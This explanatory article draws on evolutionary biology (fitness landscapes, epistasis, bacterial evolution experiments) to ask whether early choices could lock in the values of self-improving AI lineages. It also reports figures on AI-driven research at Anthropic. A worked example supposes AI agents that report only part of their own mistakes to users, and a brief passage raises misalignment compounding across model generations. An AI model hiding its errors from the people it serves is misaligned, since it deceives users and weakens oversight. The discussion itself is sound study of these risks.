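# Historical contingency and local optima in lineages of self-improving AI systems

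## What does it mean for a line of AI systems to depend on its history?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. Repeated many times, this process produces a lineage, which is a chain or branching tree of systems in which an earlier member built each later one or supplied its starting point. A lineage shows historical contingency when its later members depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. For example, a developer's choice of training method, or the random order in which a model sees its training examples, could change what the systems are like ten generations later. Such events may also make little difference, because every route leads to much the same design.

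Whether a lineage depends on its history matters most for what its systems aim at. If early choices settle the aims of every later system, the people making those choices now have a great deal of influence and few chances to correct them later. Early choices matter less if lineages end up with the same aims wherever they start, and then it is more useful to study the aims they converge on. Biologists have argued over the same question about living things for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

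### How far self-improvement has gone

In the loose sense just given, recursive self-improvement has partly begun, since models now write much of the code used to build the next models. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term more strictly as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote of this stricter sense, "We are not there yet."

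By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Models have advanced furthest where someone else has already set the goal. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers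 measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week; the agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The share had been under 1% in February. "Led" is a grade on a scale of automation, and it means that a human gives high-level instructions and supervises while the model does most of the work. None of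 the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff and models carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. Claude models therefore helped measure their own lineage's share of the work, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentage.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, or 1.4 times when it included models from other labs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range for the first estimate as roughly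 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, however, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning behind the 80%.

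Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a larger change in the research itself, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights those two inputs equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to methods, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's guess for the present boost to labour is higher, perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty.

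Humans still decide which problems are worth working on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It is hard to say how long that will last. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and it asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a more direct test of judgement, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon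 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

These remaining human decisions matter more than the time spent on them suggests. Whoever decides which results to trust sets the selection criterion, the score or judgement that determines which variants are developed further. While people outside the lineage control the criterion, they can apply the same one to two different lineages, or change it when they dislike where one of them is heading. Some of that control is already moving to AI systems. For example, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can merge.

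### Replaying the tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Selection and physics would be the same each time, but Gould thought the outcome depended on accidents, which would differ.

The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould had described two different replay experiments, as Blount, Lenski and Losos recount in their 2018 review, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. In one, the tape restarts from exactly the same conditions, which tests whether evolution is contingent in the sense of being unpredictable, so that one starting point can lead to several outcomes. In the other, something small is different at the outset, which tests for contingency as causal dependence,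 meaning that the outcome depends on what came before it.

Unpredictability and dependence on history can each occur without the other. If a company drew its final model by lot from a fixed pool, nobody could predict the draw, but the company's earlier models would have no effect on it. By contrast, a training procedure with no randomness might always turn starting model A into one design and starting model B into another. Every rerun from A would give the same design, even though the design depends entirely on the starting model. So a researcher who trains one system ten times with different random seeds and gets ten nearly identical results has learned that the process is predictable from that start, but not whether a different starting system would have led elsewhere.

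The philosopher of science Eric Desjardins joined the two meanings in an account of path dependence. A path-dependent system has several possible paths out of its initial state and several possible outcomes, and the path it takes changes how probable each outcome is. Written out, there must be at least two paths and one outcome for which

P(outcome | path 1) ≠ P(outcome | path 2).

On this account, the starting conditions are the earliest part of the history, and a later accident can matter as much as a different start. Gould's two replays therefore test the same property at different points in that history. Dependence on history also comes in degrees, because some events make an outcome impossible or certain, while others only change its probability.

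Beatty also requires that the history could have gone differently, a condition that is easy to overlook when applying the idea from biology to engineering. If any competent developer would have made the same early choice for the same good reasons, later systems depend on that choice but are not contingent on it in Beatty's sense. Much of what looks like accident in the history of AI may have resulted from such choices. Showing that a choice was contingent requires identifying an alternative that developers could realistically have taken.

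Selection works against chance. Mutations arise at random, but natural selection systematically favours the organisms that do better, and it can push populations with different histories towards the same solution. AI developers similarly keep designs that score well and drop those that don't. Whether selection erases the effects of history depends heavily on where the good designs lie relative to one another in the space of possible designs.

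### Peaks and basins in a small program

In biology, fitness is an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in a given environment. In an AI lineage, the counterpart is a system's score under the selection criterion. A fitness landscape maps every possible design to its fitness and places designs that differ by one change next to each other. Designs with high fitness form peaks, and those with low fitness form valleys.

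Take a program that answers requests from stored data. Its developers want as many answers per second as possible. They can store the data as text or in a compact binary format; they can install a parser (the component that reads the data) for text or for binary; and they can switch a cache on or off. They change one thing at a time and keep the change only if the program gets faster. With invented numbers, the whole landscape looks like this:

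| Storage format | Parser | Answers per second, cache off | Answers per second, cache on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 100 | 120 |
| Text | Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Binary | Text | 0 | 0 |
| Binary | Binary | 300 | 320 |

Developers who begin with text storage, a text parser and no cache will switch on the cache, reach 120 and stop, because changing only the format or only the parser breaks the program. They have reached a local optimum, a design that no single allowed change improves although better designs exist. The cause is epistasis, which means that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. Installing the binary parser breaks the program if the data are text but fixes it if the data are binary. If each choice instead added a fixed amount regardless of the others, the developers would reach the best design from any starting point.

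A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process reaches a given endpoint or, more loosely, tends towards it. The four broken designs in the table show why the two senses need separating. From any of them, one repair leads to the all-text program and another to the all-binary program. Developers who always take the largest available gain will end at 320, so all four designs lie in the basin of the higher peak in the strict sense. Developers who take the first improvement they try, when each is equally likely to be tried first, will end at 120 half the time. Their first repair determines which program they end with, which makes this nearly the simplest possible case of path dependence.

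The trap at 120 also depends on what counts as one change. If the developers can replace the format and the parser together, the trap disappears. The heights depend on the criterion. If the program is scored on how easily a person can inspect its data, the text version may win. Blount and colleagues make a similar point about organisms, for which a change of environment can turn hills into valleys. They also warn against relying too heavily on this picture, because real genotypes vary in so many dimensions that nobody can map all the paths an evolving population might take. The same is surely true of a large AI model with its weights, training data and tools.

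### Four conditions

The claim that early choices could trap a line of AI systems with arbitrary values is really four claims, and each could be true or false on its own evidence:

1. There are several stable endpoints at which lineages can settle.
2. Early choices affect which endpoint a lineage reaches.
3. Leaving an endpoint is hard.
4. The endpoints differ in values as well as in capability.

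If a line of AI systems has only one stable endpoint, its history affects little besides how long it takes to get there. Even if there are several endpoints, early choices may not matter, because a late event could decide between them. Early events do matter in some biological cases. In a long experiment, only one of twelve bacterial populations evolved to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it needed particular earlier mutations to do so. How hard it is to leave a local optimum depends on the budget and the permitted moves. A self-improving agent that stores its earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can go back and branch from one of them where a simple hill climber would be stuck.

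The claim about values needs its own evidence, because history can change how a system does its job without changing what the job is. A value-relevant trait is a feature that affects what a system aims at or treats as important, as distinct from how capable it is. The example program has no such trait. Its text and binary versions are separate peaks. The starting point can decide which one is reached, and one-step changes cannot cross between them, but both versions do the same job for the same users. A comparable case in biology is the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur, which Blount and colleagues describe as adapted to the same niche. Both animals find grubs in dead wood, dig through to them and pull them out. Because primates lack beaks and birds lack fingers, they evolved different anatomy for this task.

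AI lineages could develop incompatible architectures and training methods that serve much the same aims. A landscape drawn from benchmark scores cannot show whether their aims are similar, because its heights record only what the benchmark measures. Systems on distant peaks may have identical values, while systems with the same score may differ in theirs if the benchmark didn't test for them. That difference could arise even if neither lineage were stuck at a local optimum in capability. Experiments on bacteria can inform claims about where lineages end up, how early events affect them and whether they can escape local optima, but not claims about values, because bacteria have none in the relevant sense.

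A lineage can be stuck in one respect but not in others. Its basic architecture might be prohibitively hard to replace, while retraining its members to pursue different goals might be fairly easy. Its values are trapped only if the traits relevant to them are hard to change, perhaps because capabilities have come to depend on those traits as the parser depends on the storage format. Anyone who claims such a dependence would have to demonstrate it.

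Anthropic raises a more direct possibility, that the rare misalignment of today's models could compound as those models build their successors. It also acknowledges that well-aligned models might find solutions that humans have missed. Both are conjectures about how values pass from one generation to the next, and neither requires a rugged landscape. Arguments that an AI system's values could persist for very long periods concern how long a difference in values would last once it existed. They don't establish whether lineages with different beginnings would come to differ in their values, and only measuring those values can answer that question.

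## When does a search that always climbs get stuck?

The developers of the example program got stuck because neither half of the repair they needed worked without the other. Only some kinds of epistasis cause this problem. Biologists have identified which ones do, and have begun to measure how much they matter in practice.

### Two changes, four designs

Suppose developers can make two changes to an AI agent. Change A makes it plan before it acts, and change B makes it check its work afterwards. Version 00 of the agent has neither change, 10 has only A, 01 has only B, and 11 has both. They score 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 on the developers' test, in that order. Planning and checking each help on their own, but an agent that does both runs out of time on too many tasks.

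If f is the score, the epistasis between A and B is

ε = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00).

ε is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. Here ε = −0.4, because A adds 0.2 on its own but subtracts 0.2 when B is present. If ε were zero, the effects of A and B would add up.

Whether the search gets trapped depends on the signs of the effects more than on the size of ε. The table keeps the first three scores and varies the score of 11:

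| Score of 11 | Effect of A without B, then with B | Effect of B without A, then with A | Type of epistasis | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | +0.20, +0.20 | +0.10, +0.10 | None | 11 |
| 1.25 | +0.20, +0.15 | +0.10, +0.05 | Magnitude | 11 |
| 1.15 | +0.20, +0.05 | +0.10, −0.05 | Sign | 10 |
| 0.90 | +0.20, −0.20 | +0.10, −0.30 | Reciprocal sign | 10 and 01 |

In magnitude epistasis, one change alters how much the other helps, but not whether it helps. In sign epistasis, at least one change helps or harms depending on whether the other is present. In reciprocal sign epistasis, this is true of both changes, and it is the only case in which the four possible designs (neither change, either one alone, or both) have two peaks. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* (2011) describes a case from an evolution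 experiment in which two mutations each helped alone but not together.

A search that starts at 00 can step to 10 or 01 and stops at whichever it reaches, so the first step decides the outcome. In a common model of evolution, the chance of each improvement is proportional to its relative gain, so the search ends at 10 two times in three. Developers who test both changes and keep the better one will always end at 10.

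Each agent in this example also has a value score, which the developers don't measure. It is the share of its own mistakes that the agent reports to its users: 0.5 for 00, 0.2 for 10, 0.9 for 01 and 0.6 for 11. Over many reruns from 00, the final agent reports 43% of its mistakes on average (2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.9). If the value scores of 10 and 01 were swapped, the average would rise to 67%, but the search would take each route as often as before, because it compares only test scores. If the developers instead selected on the sum of the original value score and the test score, the four agents would get 1.5, 1.4, 2.0 and 1.5. Then 01 would be the only peak, and the order of the changes would no longer matter.

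### From one square to a whole landscape

A larger landscape contains many such squares, one for every design and every pair of changes to it. *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues, 2011) proves that a landscape can have several peaks only if at least one square shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

To see why, suppose that every part of a design has two states, that no two designs score the same, and that the landscape has two peaks. Of all the routes between the peaks that change one part at a time, pick the one whose lowest design scores highest, and call that design m. Its neighbours on the route, a and b, both score higher, and each differs from m by one change. Let d be the design with both of those changes. If d scored higher than m, the route could go through d instead and its lowest point would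 be higher, which contradicts the choice of route. So d scores lower than m, and a and b score higher than both, just as 10 and 01 score higher than 00 and 11. Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, measured a landscape with 19 peaks, built from variants of a bacterial repressor protein and the DNA it binds. They found this pattern, called reciprocal sign epistasis, at the lowest points of the best routes between peaks.

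A square with reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee several peaks. Suppose a third change, C, gives the agent faster tools, so that it has time both to plan and to check. With C, the four designs score 1.05, 1.3, 1.25 and 1.5. The square without C still has reciprocal sign epistasis, but 10 and 01 are no longer peaks, because adding C improves both. From there the search can reach the design with all three changes, which is the only peak. Poelwijk and colleagues argued that no test confined to local interactions can guarantee several peaks. Counting the squares with reciprocal sign epistasis does give an upper limit on the number of peaks, since Pudwell, Chenette and colleagues (2022) proved that a landscape with k peaks has at least k − 1 of them.

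### How many peaks should there be?

The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the landscape picture in 1932, feared that natural selection would carry a species to the nearest peak and leave it there. He expected there to be "innumerable other peaks that will be higher" (quoted in Krug and Oros, 2023, *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*). Stuart Kauffman's NK model later let researchers vary the ruggedness of a landscape and study the effects.

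In the NK model a design has N parts, each with two states. Every part contributes to the score, and its contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts:

F = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N.

The model draws each contribution at random for every combination of the K + 1 states it depends on. When K = 0, each part has a best state regardless of the other parts, so the landscape has one peak. When K = N − 1, changing any part redraws every contribution, so neighbouring designs have unrelated scores.

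The number of peaks in this fully random case is easy to work out. A design is a peak if it scores higher than its N neighbours. Any of those N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N designs in all, the expected number of peaks is

2^N / (N + 1),

which is about 93 for N = 10.

For smaller K, the simplest version divides the parts into separate blocks of K + 1, with interactions only inside each block. The whole design is at a peak when every block is at one of its own peaks, so multiplying the expected number of peaks in each block gives the expected number for the whole design. With ten parts, this is about 4 for K = 1 and 28 for K = 4. Krug and Oros report that other ways of arranging the interactions usually give similar numbers when N is large.

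The landscapes of real molecules vary widely in ruggedness. *How far can you go?* (Kell and Roberts, 2026) cites a survey of every possible ten-letter aptamer (a short strand that binds a target protein), whose results fit a K below 1. Estimates of K for protein folding run from 1 to 3, and some protein landscapes are far more rugged.

### What measured landscapes look like

To find out how often a climbing search ends on a poor peak, researchers can't just count peaks; they need to measure nearly every combination of a set of changes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) did this in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* for a small piece of one *E. coli* gene, which encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited nine DNA letters, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, and grew the variants together with the drug. They obtained fitness values for 99.7%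 of the variants by sequencing the mixture before and after.

The landscape has 514 peaks. Krug and Oros calculate that a completely random landscape on the working variants would have about 644, so this one is very rugged. Most of the peaks, 408 of them, are less fit than the unedited gene. But when Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations starting from random variants, 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks.

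The count of peaks is misleading here because it gives every peak the same weight, however few designs lead to it. Papkou and colleagues used a loose definition of a peak's basin of attraction, which includes every variant with some uphill route to the peak. The median low peak had a basin of 28 variants, while the median high peak had one of 93,597, or 69% of the connected landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compared the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn because their slopes are so wide. The slopes are wide partly because all 74 high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at a crucial position. In most of the successful simulations, the population acquired one of these amino acids in its first step, which put it on slopes that many high peaks share.

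Because the high peaks share slopes, a search can easily reach one of them, but it is hard to predict which. Any two high peaks had about 90% of their basins in common, and almost half of all variants could reach all 74. A thousand simulations from a single starting variant typically ended at about 31 different high peaks, and on average the most common endpoint accounted for only 36% of the runs. In such a landscape, selection rules out most of the bad outcomes, but which of the good ones is reached still depends on the order in which mutations arise.

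Which peak a population reaches can matter later, even if it makes little difference to fitness at the time. Papkou and colleagues point out that some mutations on the high peaks also protect against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, while another does not. Populations that do equally well against the original drug could therefore fare very differently against the modified one. This resembles the case of the agents, whose reporting of mistakes was not measured, although drug resistance has nothing to do with values.

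Other measured landscapes are harder to climb. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024), Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner studied TetR, a protein that switches genes off by binding to DNA nearby. They varied eight letters of the binding site and measured how strongly the protein repressed a fluorescent marker gene with each variant. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026), the same three researchers applied the method to CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that each control many genes. In these studies, a high peak is a binding site that regulates more strongly than a natural reference site.

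| Landscape | Variants in the landscape | Peaks | High peaks | Simulated searches that reached a high peak | Average overlap between basins of high peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* enzyme | 135,178 | 514 | 74 (14%) | 76.5% | 90% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 58 (3%) | 20% | 17% |
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 (3%) | 10% | 48% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 (7%) | 15% | 42% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 (8%) | 13% | 36% |

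High peaks had larger basins than low ones in all five landscapes. In the landscapes of the three global regulators, searches reached high peaks almost three times as often as when the researchers randomly shuffled the same measurements among the variants. Still, most searches ended on low peaks. The outcome also depended heavily on the starting variant. Over 70% of starting variants never led to a high peak in a thousand attempts, while the rest usually led to several high peaks.

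The gap between 76.5% and 10–20% partly reflects different standards. The unedited enzyme was poorly suited to the antibiotic, so beating it was easy. The natural TetR site already works very well, and only 78 of 17,851 variants beat it. The regulator landscapes are also missing data. The TetR study had reliable measurements for only 27% of possible variants, and the later study for 49% to 66%. A variant can look like a peak only because nobody measured its better neighbour, and a missing variant can also break an uphill route, so these landscapes may be easier to climb than they appear. All the percentages come from simulating evolution on the measured variants, not from watching bacteria evolve.

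### Do many dimensions provide a way round?

The geneticist Ronald Fisher doubted that high-dimensional landscapes have many peaks. In a 1931 letter, he argued that most level places in them are saddles, which rise in some directions and fall in others. A design with a thousand parts can be a peak only if changing any one of them would make it worse, which seems very unlikely. If this is right, AI systems with billions of adjustable parts should hardly ever get stuck.

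The strength of the argument depends on whether the directions are independent. They are not independent in a random landscape, because a design with a high score beats most of its neighbours. A design with N two-state parts is therefore a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). If each change were a separate coin toss, the probability would be much smaller, 1/2^N, and the whole landscape would have about one peak. In a random landscape, going from 10 parts to 20 cuts the share of designs that are peaks from 9% to 5%, but raises the number of peaks from 93 to about 50,000 because there are so many more designs.

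Extra dimensions can also let the search take detours, undoing a change and redoing it later. Krug and Oros give results for random landscapes where designs have very many parts and the search starts from a design that differs from the best one in every part. If each part has two states, an uphill route to the best design exists about 12% of the time. With four states, it exists about 49% of the time. If the search can never undo a change, the chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

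However, a new dimension helps agents escape a trap only if it interacts with the changes that caused the trap. Change C let the agents escape because it gave them time both to plan and to check. If C had simply added 0.1 to every score, both peaks would have remained.

In the block version of the NK model, parts interact only within their own block, so whether a search gets stuck in one block doesn't depend on the others. If 100 parts are split into 50 pairs, each pair has two peaks with probability 1/3. A search that starts with every part in the wrong state has a 2/3 chance of an uphill route to the best state in each pair, but only a (2/3)⁵⁰ chance, about 1.6 in a billion, of such a route in all 50. It therefore almost never reaches the best design. A search that starts at random and chooses with equal probability among the available improvements still does fairly well, ending with only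 about 8 of the 50 pairs in their second-best state. A landscape with 17 two-peaked pairs, about the expected number, has 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, peaks, so repeated searches would tend to finish with similar scores but different designs.

Detours mattered more in some measured landscapes than in others. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, suggest that bypasses through extra dimensions, along with ridges and plateaus, help explain why rugged landscapes are often easy to climb. But Papkou and colleagues found that detours mattered little in the enzyme they studied. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct route had been open. Detours mattered more for TetR, where uphill routes were about two mutations longer than the direct distance.

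There may also be no direct route that climbs at every step. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion different orders. According to Krug and Oros, none of these orders increases the protein's binding strength at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, so the virus must have taken an indirect route, tolerated some losses in binding strength, or gained from something other than tighter binding.

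### Changing the rules of the search

Larger steps remove some traps. In the example program, if the agent's developers can swap planning for checking in one move, 01 is no longer a peak, because 10 is now its neighbour and scores higher. In a random landscape, a design with n neighbours has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being a peak. With ten parts and up to two changes at a time, each design has 55 neighbours instead of 10, and the expected number of peaks falls from 93 to 18. Allowing three changes reduces it to about 6, but developers may then have to test up to 175 alternatives before concluding that none is better. An AI system that can predict which large changes will work could avoid much of that testing.

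Accepting a worse design for a while is another way out. In a small population, chance alone can spread a harmful mutation, and biologists call this genetic drift. In the Moran model, a standard model of a population of M individuals, a single mutant with fitness f₂ takes over from a type with fitness f₁ with probability

P = (1 − f₁/f₂) / (1 − (f₁/f₂)^M).

If the agents were organisms stuck at 01, they would have to pass through 00 to reach the higher peak, lowering their fitness from f₁ = 1.1 to f₂ = 1.0. Genetic drift would carry them through this first step with a probability of about 6% in a population of 10, and about 7 in a million in a population of 100. AI lineages don't have genetic drift, but a noisy test could have a similar effect. Developers who judge an agent from a few runs will sometimes keep a worse one by mistake.

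The population size that reaches the highest first peak depends on the landscape. In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, Servajean and Bitbol (2023) measured the height of that peak in simulated NK landscapes with three parts and K = 1. Among the landscapes with more than one peak, larger populations always did better in about 40%, and an intermediate size was best in about 30%. Large populations favour bigger gains, but they no longer take routes that pass through a slight dip in fitness. On all eight measured landscapes, very large populations did better than the smallest possible ones, though two landscapes clearly favoured an intermediate size.

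Westmann and colleagues found that shrinking the simulated population to 100 raised the share of searches reaching a high peak from 10% to 18% for CRP, from 15% to 20% for Fis and from 13% to 21% for IHF, but made no difference for TetR. Always taking the largest available gain lowered the share by one to five percentage points for the three global regulators (CRP, Fis and IHF).

The landscape can change. Li and colleagues describe how a set of variants can be hard to navigate in one environment and easy in another. Servajean and Bitbol modelled antibiotic landscapes in which mutations that help at high doses are harmful without the drug. These landscapes are smooth at very low and very high doses and most rugged in between.

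The selection criterion can also create peaks, even when the underlying trait has no epistasis. Suppose planning and checking each add one page to the agent's report, so that an agent with neither writes zero pages and an agent with both writes two. If the testers prefer exactly one page, the agents with only one of the two (10 and 01) both become peaks. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* (2022) shows that selecting for an intermediate value of a trait can produce reciprocal sign epistasis and can also remove it.

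A changing criterion can erase the effects of history or bring them back. If the developers relax the time limit so that 11 scores 1.4, agents at 10 and 01 both climb to 11 and report 60% of their mistakes, so their earlier difference disappears. If the developers then restore the old limit, the score of 11 falls back to 0.9 and the search moves to 10 or 01 again. When the chance of each step is proportional to its gain, the search goes to 10 three times in five and to 01 otherwise.

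## What happens when microbial evolution is run again?

Computers simulated the climbs on the measured landscapes. Live microbes mutate and compete for food, so experiments with them can show how much history matters without anyone first mapping the landscape. Researchers can found many populations from copies of a single cell, follow them for thousands of generations, and freeze samples that will grow again years later.

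### Three designs

In the simplest and most common design, the parallel replay, identical populations evolve side by side under the same conditions. Any lasting differences between them come from chance, such as which mutations arise first.

A historical difference experiment has two phases. Populations first acquire different histories, for example by evolving in separate flasks or on different foods. Researchers then move them all to the same new environment and see whether they become alike. They usually run several copies of each population through the second phase to distinguish the effects of history from those of chance.

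In an analytic replay, researchers thaw frozen samples from several points in one population's past and let each evolve again. If an outcome recurs only from the later samples, something that happened between the earlier and later samples probably made it more likely.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 14 compared populations with different histories, and only 5 restarted evolution from frozen ancestors, with a few studies combining designs. Restarting from frozen ancestors is the best way to find out when a population became likely to evolve something new, so the evidence on that point is thin.

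### Twelve populations from one cell

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations. Glucose limits their growth, so selection favours cells that use it well.

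The populations have changed in many of the same ways. All twelve became much fitter than their ancestor, grew faster and evolved larger cells. The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution*, a page by the experiment's researchers, reports that three genes out of more than 4,000 acquired lasting mutations in every population, though the exact change to the DNA nearly always differed. The researchers also compared gene activity in two of the populations at 20,000 generations and found that it was more similar between the two than between either one and the ancestor. A mutation in the gene *spoT* accounted for many of the changes in one population. The other had no *spoT* mutation, so a mutation elsewhere must have had much the same effect.

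The populations differ more in abilities that their daily routine doesn't require. After 2,000 generations, they varied at least ten times as much in their performance on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is two glucose units joined together. Some later lost the ability to grow on maltose, through mutations that also made them resistant to phage lambda, a virus they had never encountered.

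### Adaptation, chance and history

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) used those differences on maltose in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations.

Their analysis splits the final value of a trait into parts. For replicate j of founder i,

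x_ij = m + h_i + c_ij.

Here m is the average over all populations, h_i is how far the descendants of founder i lie from that average, and c_ij is how far one replicate lies from the others with the same founder. Adaptation is the change in m from start to end, history is the spread of the h values, and chance is the spread of the c values. By measuring each population repeatedly, the researchers could remove measurement error from the estimate of chance.

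With invented numbers for three founders, the results might look like this:

| Founder | Fitness at start | Fitness of three replicates at end | Cell volume at start | Cell volume of three replicates at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.46, 0.56, 0.66 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.23, 1.25, 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.64, 0.74, 0.84 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.28, 1.30, 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.82, 0.92, 1.02 |

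Average fitness rises by 0.35. The standard deviation between the founders' averages falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the standard deviation among replicates of one founder is only 0.02, so adaptation has a much larger effect on fitness than history or chance. Average cell volume, however, rises by just 0.04, and the standard deviation between the founders' averages barely falls, from 0.20 to 0.18. Chance produces a standard deviation of 0.10 among replicates of one founder.

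In the real experiment, the twelve clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start, but their descendants had similar fitness by the end. History and chance influenced cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, more strongly than they influenced fitness itself.

Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, conclude from this study and a later one that history tends to matter less for traits that determine fitness than for traits that hardly affect it. This is plausible because selection removes differences that affect fitness but leaves others alone until mutation or drift changes them. Selection on test scores would similarly leave alone an aim that made no difference to an AI system's scores.

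Weakly selected traits can still change. The bacteria lost their ability to grow on maltose while there was no selection for or against it. The strength of selection on a trait can also differ between environments. Cell size still reflected much of its earlier history after the bacteria evolved on maltose, yet all twelve populations had evolved larger cells on glucose.

### Why unequal founders catch up

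Populations that start behind often catch up because of diminishing returns, a form of epistasis in which a beneficial mutation helps a fit strain less than a less fit one. Suppose each new mutation closes a tenth of the distance between a strain's fitness and a ceiling of 1.5. Two founders with fitness 0.8 and 1.2 start 0.4 apart. After ten mutations each, even if the strains have none in common, their fitness is about 1.26 and 1.40, a difference of 0.14.

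Kryazhimskiy and colleagues found strong signs of this pattern in yeast in 2014, as summarised in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh and colleagues, 2023). History explained about half of the variation in fitness across the second-phase populations, mostly because populations with less fit founders improved faster, but it had no detectable effect on which mutations they acquired. Kryazhimskiy's team proposed that a mutation's benefit depends only on how fit the strain already is, not on which mutations made it that fit. If that were true everywhere, someone who knew a population's current fitness could ignore its history when predicting how its fitness would change.

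A population's earlier environment can affect how much fitness it gains later. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) evolved 16 populations of *E. coli* on four foods for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to the same new environment for another 1,000. Populations that began the second phase with similar fitness ended it with very different fitness, depending on their earlier food. Those that had evolved on acetate gained the most.

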